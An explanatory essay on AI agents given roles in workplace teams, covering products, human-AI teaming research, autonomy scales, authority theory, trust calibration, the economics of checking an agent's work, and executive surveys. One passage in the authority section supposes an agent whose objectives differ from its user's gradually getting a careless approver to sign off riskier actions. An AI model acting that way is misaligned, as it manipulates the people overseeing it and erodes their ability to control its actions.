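# AI agents as team members: what organisations expect of them and how people oversee them

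## What makes an AI agent a team member

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal a person has given it. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but the same model becomes one if it can also open files, send emails or change records in a database, and can decide for itself which of these to do next. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which can act independently, from other AI systems, which only return text in a conversation.

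Since the mid-2020s, some organisations have done more than give such software to individual employees. They give an agent its own name and account, a place in the team's group chat and an ongoing job, and some list it on the organisational chart. Vendors and managers call these agents teammates, virtual colleagues or AI employees. These terms are imprecise, and people have used "teammate" both for a program that suggests labels for photographs and for one that files bug reports without being asked. It is therefore safer to start from how the work is arranged than from what the agent is called.

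### Four arrangements

Whether an AI agent counts as a team member depends mostly on who starts the work, how many people the agent serves, how long it stays, and what it may do without asking.

| Arrangement | Who starts the work | Whom it serves | How long it stays | What it may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, every time | One user | One task | Produce an output |
| Assistant | Its user | One user | Many tasks, with that user's settings | Steps within a task, on that user's permissions |
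| Team member | Anyone in the group, or the agent itself | A group | As long as the group keeps it | Whatever the group's administrator allows |
| AI employee | The role: an invoice arrives, and that is enough | Everyone who deals with the role | Until the organisation ends the role | Whatever its formal role allows |

An AI employee is roughly a team member with a formal role. Wiles and colleagues define it as an agent to which an organisation has assigned a standardised role, for example by giving it access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. They add that the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates.

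Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026 for the workplace chat program Slack, can act as either an assistant or a team member. When someone sends it a private message, it uses the tools that person has connected, and its use is charged to that person's account, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*. When someone tags it in a channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the organisation, with the access an administrator chose for that channel. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in the channel deals with the same Claude, can see what it is doing and can take over the conversation from the last person. It also remembers what it reads in the channel and schedules tasks for itself. If the organisation turns on "ambient" behaviour, it follows up on threads that have gone quiet.

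Microsoft distinguishes three ways an agent can access content in its office software. The agent can act on behalf of a user, with access that lasts only for the request. It can act as an application, with a fixed scope of access. Or it can have its own user identity, with access that persists and grows as people share things with it. An agent with its own identity may hold documents that some people in a conversation have no right to see, and it may draw on those documents when answering them unless guardrails prevent it. An assistant that uses its user's permissions does not create this problem, because it can reach only what the user can already open.

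### One invoice, step by step

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the AI employee with an invented example. A mid-sized firm has an agent called Heath Ledger in accounts payable, the part of the finance department that pays suppliers. The agent has a job title, a job description, monthly performance reviews and a line on the finance team's workflow chart. Staff reach it through a shared inbox or a chat thread.

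Suppose a supplier bills this firm for 40 chairs at $210 each, but the purchase order lists them at $190. The work might then run as follows.

1. Before any invoice arrives, people decide which records the agent can read, which cases count as routine and which actions it may take. This is the first chance to intervene, and the cheapest.
2. The invoice reaches the inbox. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount ($8,400) and the due date. Nobody has to look.
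3. The agent matches the invoice to the purchase order and finds that the bill is $800 too high.
4. It drafts a short approval memo that sets out the mismatch, attaches links to the documents and recommends an action: approve, reject or hold. Here it would presumably recommend a hold.
5. It sends the packet to the budget owner, the person whose budget pays for the chairs, who can dispute the price or accept it. Had a document been missing, the agent would have asked whoever submitted the invoice, and that person might also have spotted something wrong.
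6. Once the budget owner has settled the price, the agent schedules the invoice for the next payment run.
7. A manager signs off, or refuses. The agent cannot release the money without that signature.

If an invoice's prices match, the agent can schedule the payment without human involvement. Nobody has to look at the invoice until the manager signs, working from a summary that the agent wrote.

Oversight is everything people do to direct, check, correct or stop an agent, from setting its access in step 1 to refusing a payment in step 7. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting, as it must before money leaves the firm. Escalation means passing a decision or work to someone else for further review, as the budget owner would by sending the price gap to the purchasing department. A named owner is the person who answers for what a particular agent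 does.

Approval steps are already an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a team can require its agent to ask permission before it edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. Whether an agent has a named owner depends on the organisation. The agent Heath Ledger has a manager who approves payments, but Wiles and colleagues do not say who would be responsible if it had been matching invoices to the wrong orders for a month. They recommend that firms pair each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work.

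### From aircraft crews to group chats

The idea of a machine as a team member is older than today's AI agent products. Much of the research behind it, often called "human-autonomy teaming", studied how people in aviation and defence coordinate with a machine that has taken over one of the crew's jobs. For example, *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance flight in which a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator had separate jobs and could not swap. According to the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), all-human crews in drone-crew studies of this sort often did better than crews with an AI member because they coordinated better.

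The concept of a team in this work came from psychology. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report that dealt largely with military uses, used a 1992 definition of a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and come together to address a particular goal. On this view, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The report also quoted the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted a sustained research initiative on human-AI teaming under the national laboratories.

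Office software companies adopted the word and changed its meaning. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that in early November 2025 Microsoft published, then withdrew, a notice describing "agentic users" as "enterprise-grade virtual colleagues" with email addresses, chat accounts and a place on the organisational chart. Microsoft kept the feature, and its developer guide, *Agent 365 Identity*, says that an agentic user can have a mailbox, appears on the chart and responds to mentions like anyone else, but cannot have a password. The accompanying management system, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 18 November, includes a registry of every agent in the organisation so that administrators can find and quarantine unsanctioned ones.

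OpenAI's workspace agents followed in April 2026. A team can build an agent, share it, and leave it running on a schedule. OpenAI's own accountants use one to prepare parts of the month-end close, which is similar to Heath Ledger's work. When Claude Tag arrived in June, Fortune (2026) described it as a challenger to start-ups and large technology companies already selling tools that work like virtual employees.

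Coding agents moved the same way. In August, Slack promoted Slack Code by arguing that most work with coding agents happens between one person and one agent, where nobody else can see it, and that a shared channel would let the whole team watch and steer (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). Ando, a chat service where agents join channels and enter discussions unasked, followed in September. Legouge (2026), in *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail*, wondered whether this would make work easier or just add noise. Three days later, Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, reported that OpenAI was opening a shared space for projects and agents and bringing ChatGPT to Slack and Microsoft Teams.

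"Team member" now has two senses. In the aircraft, it meant that the crew could not do the job without the machine. In the chat channel, it means that the agent is shared, stays around and sometimes starts work on its own. Heath Ledger fits the second sense easily but the first rather badly, since a competent clerk could do everything it does.

### What the experiments studied

Much of the laboratory research on human-AI teams fits neither sense. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers up to April 2025 with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, and selected 53 experimental papers, which reported 54 studies. They coded each study by how much the members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how information flowed, then grouped studies with the same combination of these features.

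Hughes and Habli called the largest group, 18 studies or about a third, "AI Assistant". In these studies, one AI makes a recommendation and one person makes the decision. In one of them, the AI suggested what a photograph showed (a church, a golf ball, an Old English sheepdog) and the person chose the final label. The person could have done the whole task alone. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to say how the AI in such a pair is more than a simple tool, though the papers call the pair a team. The next largest group, 11 studies, looks more like the aircraft crew, with three or more members who have different jobs and work together closely.

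In Hughes and Habli's review, 25 studies (46%) would drop out under a strict definition, which requires that the AI have capabilities of its own and that people perceive it as a teammate. Eighteen of these study an assistant under a person's command. The other seven fail because the person and the AI did the same job side by side, for instance as two players in the car-football game *Rocket League*. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the share of assistants when it cites the review as showing that nearly half of this literature studies such assistants.

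A bigger problem than the labels is that these experiments are a weak guide to what happens when an agent stays in a team's chat for months. Hughes and Habli treat lifespan as one thing that separates a team from merely using a tool, because a team normally outlasts a single interaction. Not all the experiments specified how long their teams were meant to last, so the reviewers had to ask whether the task would be a one-off or part of a longer arrangement in a real workplace. They left lifespan out of the grouping because it was so hard to code.

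In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and AI-supported collaboration in full and found the same looseness. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI, 14 used team or collaboration terms. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output, a basic detail for understanding a shared agent. Shi and colleagues chose their papers to bring out such differences, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The differences still make it unwise to apply a finding about "teams" from a study of one doctor with an AI adviser to a ward where several people deal with the same agent.

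### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Hughes and Habli doubt that a vocabulary made for human teams helps much here. They point out that, with some generosity, one could find interdependence in a car, an automatic light or a calculator.

The more serious objection to calling an AI agent a "team member" is that the term implies the obligations that human teams rely on. Qadri and colleagues note that the usual ways of holding a colleague to account assume someone who cares about reputation, feels social pressure and can be ashamed, none of which is true of software. Wiles and colleagues add that a firm can reward, sanction, train or reassign an employee but cannot discipline an AI system in the ordinary way. One manager they interviewed said, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". In their experiment, the label also changed how some managers checked identical documents.

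Qadri and colleagues, who studied an agent that Google's researchers had placed in more than 20 working teams, think "tool" is also the wrong word. Someone who uses a tool starts the action, sets its limits and answers for the result. The agent they studied tagged people in tasks and decided for itself when to join a conversation. They argue that calling such an agent a tool implies that the organisation has nothing to rethink. They keep "teammate" as the industry's word for this kind of product, without implying personhood, and propose treating such agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor".

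The companies that sell these agents have an obvious interest in calling them team members, and some of the paper's authors built the agent it describes. Still, the reply seems right that an agent can take a team member's place in the flow of work. That is compatible with the objection, which seems right that an agent can't carry a team member's responsibilities, so somebody else has to carry them. The agent Heath Ledger gets a performance review every month, and if the review is bad, someone can change its instructions or switch it off. But only a person can answer for the loss if the firm has paid $8,400 for chairs that never arrived.

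## Theories of authority, trust and checking

If a person must answer for what an agent does, the organisation has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need that person's consent, and how closely the person should check an action before consenting. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem, some of them decades before companies began selling "AI employees".

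### Scales of autonomy

The oldest scales of automation come from remote-controlled machinery. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels for operating undersea equipment, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that a company builds for itself. However, it is hard to use a single number to describe a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves every decision to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. They gave each function its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. For example, a clerk who used to match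 invoices to orders now reads memos about the matches.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for AI agents based on the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from capability. A program that can only do sums but runs unsupervised all day is therefore more autonomous than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action. To illustrate the scale, they keep an agent's model and tools the same and ask it at every level for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

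1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may have no way to edit the output or take over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or when it needs consent for a consequential action.
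5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

Other scales use these words for the AI. "Consultant" means the person at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, but at level 2 of one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions of AI agents, it means an AI that does substantive work only when a person calls on it.

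Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, rated tasks instead of agents. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1 to H5, and higher numbers mean more human involvement, the reverse of the autonomy scales. At H1, an agent handles the task on its own. At H3, a person and an agent work as equal partners and do better than either would alone. At H5, the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. They asked US workers and AI experts to rate the same tasks, and the workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

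Heath Ledger, the accounts-payable agent, would sit roughly as follows.

| Action | Function and how automatic it is | Role left to people | Human Agency Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the supplier, amount and date | Acquiring information: automatic | Observer | H1 |
| Match the invoice to the order | Analysing information: automatic | Observer | H1 |
| Schedule an invoice that matches | Selecting and carrying out an action: automatic | Observer | H1 |
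| Settle a price mismatch | Selecting an action: the agent recommends, a person decides | Consultant or approver | H4 |
| Release the payment | Carrying out an action: blocked until a manager signs | Approver | H1 or H2 |

"Observer" describes the role only loosely, since somebody could still remove a scheduled payment before the run. Even so, the same agent occupies very different positions, because authority attaches to individual actions rather than to the agent as a whole. Authority can also change with the case, as when a price mismatch moves the decision from the agent to the budget owner.

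The way the agent phrases its request also affects the role it gives the person. It treats the budget owner as a consultant, who knows something it does not, if it asks what price she agreed with the supplier, and as an approver if it sends her a recommended hold to confirm. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction in their example, where the agent might ask what the user wants from the report at level 3, but at level 4 picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

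The scales diverge in the bottom row of the table. Releasing a payment takes no human skill, so it belongs near H1 on the Human Agency Scale, but the firm wants a signature because of what happens if the payment is wrong. Shao and colleagues measure how much human involvement a task needs to come out well, so their scale does not capture an approval step that exists purely as a control.

A single rating for a whole agent leaves out much of this. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A buyer could not tell from a level 4 certificate for Heath Ledger whether people approve the payments or only supply the passwords. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money only after a user's simple approval may be about as risky as one that can earn it unaided. Levels 4 and 5 differ little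 in practice if users approve requests without checking them.

Some human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) doubt that levels of automation predict much about behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a colleague's critique, agreed that existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The same caution seems to apply to AI agents, because a scale can record who has permission to decide, but explaining who actually decides requires a different kind of theory.

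### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They were writing about people, such as a board and its executives, or a thesis adviser and a student. Economists call the junior party in such models the "agent", but "subordinate" avoids confusion with AI agents.

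In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at the start, at least one of which would be a disaster. Each spends effort finding out which is which. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she fails and he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it, because if she refused she would have to choose without information and might pick the disaster. They call this rubber-stamping and regard it as the best an uninformed superior can do. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps formal authority.

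The model also gives the value of becoming informed. Let B be the profit from the superior's preferred project, E the chance that she learns enough to choose it, and e the chance that the subordinate is informed. Let α be the share of B she can expect when he gets his way. Her expected payoff is then

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, less the cost of informing herself.

An increase in E is therefore worth (1 − αe) × B per unit. Suppose B is $100,000, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, and his favourite project brings his superior 90% of what her own would. Each percentage point she adds to her chance of being informed is worth $280. If those figures rise to 95% and 98%, the same percentage point is worth $69. The more competent and like-minded the subordinate is, the less reason she has to look into the matter herself, and the more often she just approves his choice.

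Heath Ledger's manager is in this position. She can refuse any payment, but she learns about each one from a memo that the agent wrote. If she signs 60 payments in half an hour, she has 30 seconds for each, enough to read the memo but not to open the purchase order. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, along with having several superiors, each of whom gets only part of the benefit of stepping in. They also observe that thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it. A manager who first sees an invoice in a packet with a recommended action gets involved similarly late. Wiles and colleagues apply the theory to argue that calling the agent an employee may shift real authority further towards it, because managers become readier to rely on its work and less willing to verify it.

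Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating applies poorly to software. They argue that a subordinate works harder at finding good projects when he expects his superior to overrule him less often. An AI agent presumably does not work less hard because a manager has overruled it, so by delegating to one the firm mostly saves the manager's time.

Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement between prior approval and full delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior may review the work afterwards and stop it. She steps in only when the loss from his choice exceeds the loss from reversing it. With invoices, cancelling a scheduled payment before the payment run takes a minute, so a review at that stage is nearly as good as prior approval. Once the money has left, the firm has to persuade the supplier to return it, and many errors would not be worth the trouble.

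Feng and colleagues also worry that a disengaged user in the approver's role will approve actions carelessly. An agent whose objectives differ from the user's could exploit this by gradually getting the user to approve riskier actions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α would be low while the superior behaved as though it were high. So deferring to an agent can be sensible, but only if the agent deserves it on the task in question.

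### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. The usual reference is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004). People who trust an agent too much let its errors through, and those who trust it too little redo good work. Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it, but they can count instances of reliance, which is what people do with the agent's work.

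Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 of an agent's invoices, of which the agent got 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's work is correct | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent's work is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The reviewer accepted 90% of the correct invoices (81 of 90) and rejected 40% of the wrong ones (4 of 10). Both figures are needed to judge her. She was right about 85 invoices in total. A colleague who accepted everything without reading it would have been right about 90, but would have caught none of the errors. If an accepted error costs $400 and a needless rejection costs $20, her mistakes cost $2,580 and his cost $4,000, which makes her much the better reviewer even though she was right less often.

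Her acceptance rate is also a misleading measure of how well calibrated her trust is. She accepted 87% of the agent's work, close to the 90% it gets right. But someone who accepted 87 of 100 invoices at random would match the agent's accuracy just as closely, and would let through about nine of the ten errors. A better measure is whether she is more suspicious of the invoices that are wrong.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which work was wrong. Experimenters can arrange this by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did, but a finance department usually can't. It sees what its reviewers rejected. The most important number in the table, the six for accepted errors, is the one it is least likely to have, because it finds those errors only when a supplier complains or an auditor arrives, if at all.

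Offices therefore tend to rely on an agent's track record. If it has handled a thousand invoices and people found twenty mistakes, they put its error rate at 2%. That rate holds only for the mix of work on which it was measured. Suppose nine in ten of those invoices were domestic, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest were foreign, with an error rate of 11%. The average is 2%. If the firm expands abroad and half of its invoices become foreign, the average rises to 6%, even though the agent has not changed.

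After an update to its underlying model, Heath Ledger keeps its name, its inbox and its line on the workflow chart, but it may start making mistakes in places where its reviewer has learned not to look. A human clerk's name is a fairly good guide to whether the same person with the same habits is doing the work. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that each cover an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. Their examples are modest, such as giving the agent a tool for changing a database or moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

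Rebuilding the agent's record after an update takes time, and someone has to pay for the checks. If reviewers carefully check 150 invoices and find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 2%. The standard rule of thumb for the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of error-free cases.

### When a check pays

Whether to check a given piece of work depends on four quantities: the chance p that it contains an error, the loss L if the error goes through, the chance d that the reviewer catches it, and the cost c of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the firm pays c. A check is therefore worth making when

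p × L × d > c.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, an error costs $400, and a check costs $3 of a reviewer's time. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves 0.02 × $400 × 0.6 = $4.80 per check on average, which is more than the check costs. A reviewer who catches 35% saves $2.80, which is less. Checking saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 37.5% of errors.

The weaker reviewer could limit her checks to invoices where a mistake would cost more than about $430, the point at which checking starts to pay. Or the firm could help her check better, for example by showing the purchase order next to the invoice on her screen, which would raise d and probably lower c.

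Under this condition, improving an agent can let more errors through. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 1%. A check by the better reviewer is now worth $2.40, less than it costs, so she stops checking. Before the update, the agent made 20 errors per 1,000 invoices and she missed 8. Now it makes 10 and all of them go through. The firm is still better off, because its total cost per 1,000 invoices falls from $6,200 ($3,200 in errors and $3,000 in checking) to $4,000. But it makes more wrong payments, and no one is checking whether the error rate goes back up.

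A second reviewer adds less than the first. After the better reviewer has checked the invoices, only 0.8% still contain an error, so another equally good check is worth $1.92. This assumes the second reviewer catches errors independently of the first. If both read the same memo and it leaves out a fact, the second check is worth even less.

The cost of checking also includes needless rejections. The reviewer in the table of 100 invoices rejected one in ten correct invoices. At $20 per needless rejection and an error rate of 2%, this adds $1.96 to the average cost of a check, bringing it to $4.96. A check worth $4.80 would then cost more than it saves.

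### Why a rational worker may check too little

So far, the person who decides whether to check has also borne the loss. Usually, though, the firm loses the $400, while the reviewer spends the time. If a missed error costs her the equivalent of $100 in embarrassment and extra work, a check is worth $1.20 to her and costs $3, so she skips it even though the firm would have wanted it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap mathematically. A worker can do a single task by hand, give it to an AI system and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. She knows how often the AI succeeds. Putting more effort into checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. She gains from success, loses from failure and from the effort she spends, and chooses the option that is best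 for her on balance. The institution has its own gains and losses, and Huang and colleagues define worker quality as the value the institution gets from her choice.

The checking condition from the previous section reappears in the model as a "verification surplus". The chance of error is the AI's failure rate. The loss becomes what the worker stands to gain by fixing the error: her stake in success, times the chance that her own attempt succeeds, less the effort of redoing the work. The main difference is that she chooses how hard to check, so the chance of catching an error and the cost of the check rise together. (In the paper, the letter d stands for delegation, not detection.)

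The paper gives a numerical example of how the worker's interests diverge from the institution's. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. In the example, the worker needs 1.5 units of effort to do the task by hand and is poor at spotting AI errors. If she delegates the task, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points, so she loses 1.4 units but saves 1.5 in effort. She comes out 0.1 ahead, so she delegates. The institution loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains 0.45 from the saved effort, leaving it 2.15 worse off.

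She does not check either. Checking at full effort would lower her payoff by 1 unit, and catching one AI error in six would raise it by about 0.5. For the institution, the same check would add about 1.1 units and take away 0.3. Her reasoning is sound, and Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. The usual remedies for overreliance, such as warning people that the AI makes errors, would not help someone who already knows the error rate.

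The model also produces sudden changes in behaviour. A worker's benefit from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates everything if the benefit is positive and nothing if it is negative. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch her from one to the other. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose two workers both need 1.25 units of effort to do the task by hand, but their checking abilities are 0.24 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weaker checker does everything herself and succeeds 75% of the time. The stronger one delegates everything, catches about 23% of the AI's errors and succeeds about 71% of the time. Her slightly better checking is enough to make delegation attractive to her, but not enough for her to do it well.

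The jump occurs between manual work and delegation. Checking effort rises gradually from zero between delegating without checks and delegating with them. The jump also depends on the proportionality assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of the amount delegated, a range of partial delegation appears and the change becomes smoother. The conflict of interest remains, so the under-checking result is more robust than the jump.

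A better AI system does not necessarily improve results. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, poor checkers prefer to delegate without checking only if doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, that threshold falls to 0.7, and the workers who switch to unchecked delegation succeed 70% of the time instead of 75%. Workers who wrongly believe that the AI has improved switch at the same point, and their success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A tight time limit has a similar effect on some workers, because it rules out doing the task by hand and leads them to accept the AI's output unread.

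Huang and colleagues examine several remedies. Paying workers more for success helps in some cases and hurts in others. Rewarding checking leads a wider range of workers to check and shrinks the range in which AI makes the institution worse off, but it requires the institution to observe how much effort workers put into checking. A log can record that a manager had a purchase order open for two minutes, but not whether she read it.

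### What the models leave out

Huang and colleagues did not test these predictions, but they showed how to fit the model to data, using X-ray diagnoses by 33 clinicians. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. The researchers infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better to work without it. Before fitting the model, they removed the cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI diagnosis, about 5% of the total, because the model does not allow for them. These cases correspond to the nine correct invoices that the reviewer rejected in the table above. Where people often overrule correct work, a model that omits such cases will overstate the benefit of checking.

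The model covers one worker and one task, and treats checking ability as fixed. In an office, people who stop doing the work may lose the knowledge that let them spot errors in it, which would lower d over the years without anybody choosing it. Huang and colleagues leave this kind of deskilling, and oversight shared among several people, for later work. Several people normally oversee an agent in a team's channel, and each person who sees a dubious message may assume that somebody else has looked into it.

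These theories also cannot explain the effect of a label. In all of them, a reviewer responds to error rates, stakes and effort, so she should check identical documents in the same way. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers checked identical documents differently depending on the label.

The checking condition treats p as known, which is perhaps the omission that matters most in practice. A firm learns its agent's error rate mainly by checking, so a check has some value even when p × L × d is less than c. In the example where the error rate dropped to 1% and the reviewer rationally stopped checking, the firm also lost its means of noticing the next change. She could check 50 randomly chosen invoices a month for $150. If a later update raised the error rate to 6%, the first month's sample would contain about three errors, and she would probably catch one or two of them.

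## What executives expect agents to do

In the models above, a firm grants authority one action at a time. Executives can rarely answer surveys in that much detail. They are usually asked to agree or disagree with a statement that gives a label, such as "assistant" or "colleague", and a date. The main surveys come from consultancies that advise companies on agents and from Microsoft, which sells them, so none of the sponsors is neutral. The exact questions also matter, because similar-sounding ones have produced answers tens of percentage points apart.

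### Coworkers and colleagues

In spring 2025, the journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed people in 116 countries, whom BCG (2025) describes as executives. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,102 responses in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* and found that 76% of respondents saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

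The same respondents also described the role AI played in their organisations and the role they expected it to play in three years.

| AI's role | Now | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 26% | 61% |
| Coach | 13% | 42% |
| Mentor | 12% | 36% |
| Colleague | 11% | 35% |
| Rival | 8% | 26% |
| Boss | 5% | 18% |

Three-quarters compared agents to coworkers, but only 11% said AI was a colleague where they worked. These answers are compatible, because someone can think agents resemble coworkers even if AI doesn't have that role in their own organisation. At the time, 35% of organisations had adopted agentic AI. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 41% of them chose "coworker" without having agentic AI at work.

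Fewer people describe AI as a partner when asked how they use it. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries, conducted in February and March 2025. Asked how they approached AI most of the time, 52% said they gave it simple, direct commands, as they would a tool, and 46% said they treated it as a "thought partner". Among the 9,037 respondents whom Microsoft classed as leaders, 54% chose "thought partner". This is well below the 76% in the other survey, though the two surveys reached different people and Microsoft asked about AI in general.

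All six roles in the table grow. "Assistant" gains 35 percentage points and "boss" only 13, but "boss" grows fastest in proportion, by a factor of 3.6, because it starts from a very small share.

In the survey, 14% of respondents agreed that AI systems work independently of people now, and 39% agreed that they would in three years. For AI systems having decision-making authority, the shares were 10% and 35%. Ransbotham and colleagues present this second change as a 250% increase, which is an increase in the share of respondents who agreed. The survey did not measure how much authority AI would have, although at one point they advise companies to prepare for 250% growth in AI's decision-making authority. Nearly two-thirds of respondents did not agree that AI would have such authority even in three years.

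### Doing tasks and giving advice

Executives are most comfortable with agents that do tasks. On average, respondents to the MIT-BCG survey thought AI would be able to do 46% of their job tasks in three years. Ransbotham and colleagues call this twice as much as today, but their figure for today, 23%, is the increase in tasks AI was doing compared with a year earlier, not a share of job tasks, so the 46% has no clear starting point.

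Expectations also rise with experience of agentic AI, or at least with commitment to it. In organisations using it extensively, 49% of respondents expected AI to do their current tasks in three years, compared with 15% in organisations with no plans for it.

In April 2025, the consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that had at least begun to explore agents. The executives expected agents to be involved in most business tasks within three years, but they expected only 15% of business processes to be semi-autonomous or fully autonomous within a year, and 25% by 2028 (Capgemini, 2025). Involvement doesn't require much autonomy. An agent that drafts a memo about every invoice is involved in every payment, even if a person makes all the decisions.

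In Microsoft's survey, 46% of leaders said their companies were already using agents to fully automate workflows or processes. A company with one automated workflow out of 500 could truthfully say yes, so this figure is consistent with the 15%.

Expectations were higher in the most recent of these surveys, Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026). It found that 61% of 501 US leaders expected agents to power most of their business processes within four years, running continuously to support decisions and actions. The respondents ranged from senior managers to chief executives and answered between April and June 2026. All were involved in their organisation's agent strategy, and all the organisations were at least piloting agents.

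Advising comes next, with 42% in the MIT-BCG survey expecting AI to be a coach in three years and 36% a mentor. Among organisations that used agentic AI extensively, 79% said they were investing in AI that generates insights for a human decision-maker, compared with 54% for AI that both decides and implements. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 US leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 49% said agents helped departments make joint decisions, for instance by supplying recommendations.

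An adviser has little formal authority but, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, gains real authority whenever the person being advised has no other information. Some executives who chose "coach" over "boss" may therefore have picked more authority for AI than they intended.

### Joining and leading teams

In a Capgemini survey, over 60% of organisations expected to form human-agent teams within 12 months. But according to Capgemini's *Rise of agentic AI*, which draws on the same survey, only 38% will have agents as team members within human teams by 2028. The first figure is probably higher, despite its earlier date, because it includes agents that "function as subordinates or enhance human capabilities", which describes almost any use of an agent at work. The second includes only agents that are members of the team.

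For its second 2025 report, Capgemini surveyed 1,100 executives at companies already scaling agents. Quinn reports in *60% of Firms Planning for AI ‘Team Members’ Within a Year* that six in ten organisations expected AI to be an active team member, or a supervisor of other AI, within 12 months, up from 44% at the time of the survey. This is higher than the earlier 38% and is for a nearer date, but these companies were further along with agents. The answer also combines two roles, so it doesn't show how many executives expected AI to supervise other AI.

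KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports that 44% of leaders surveyed in the last quarter of 2025 expected agents to lead specific projects alongside human team members within two to three years. The data table published with the report gives slightly different figures for the same question.

| Expected relationship in two to three years | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents lead specific projects with human team members | 46% |
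| People primarily manage and direct agents | 27% |
| No significant change | 21% |
| Peer-to-peer, with neither consistently managing the other | 4% |
| Unsure | 2% |

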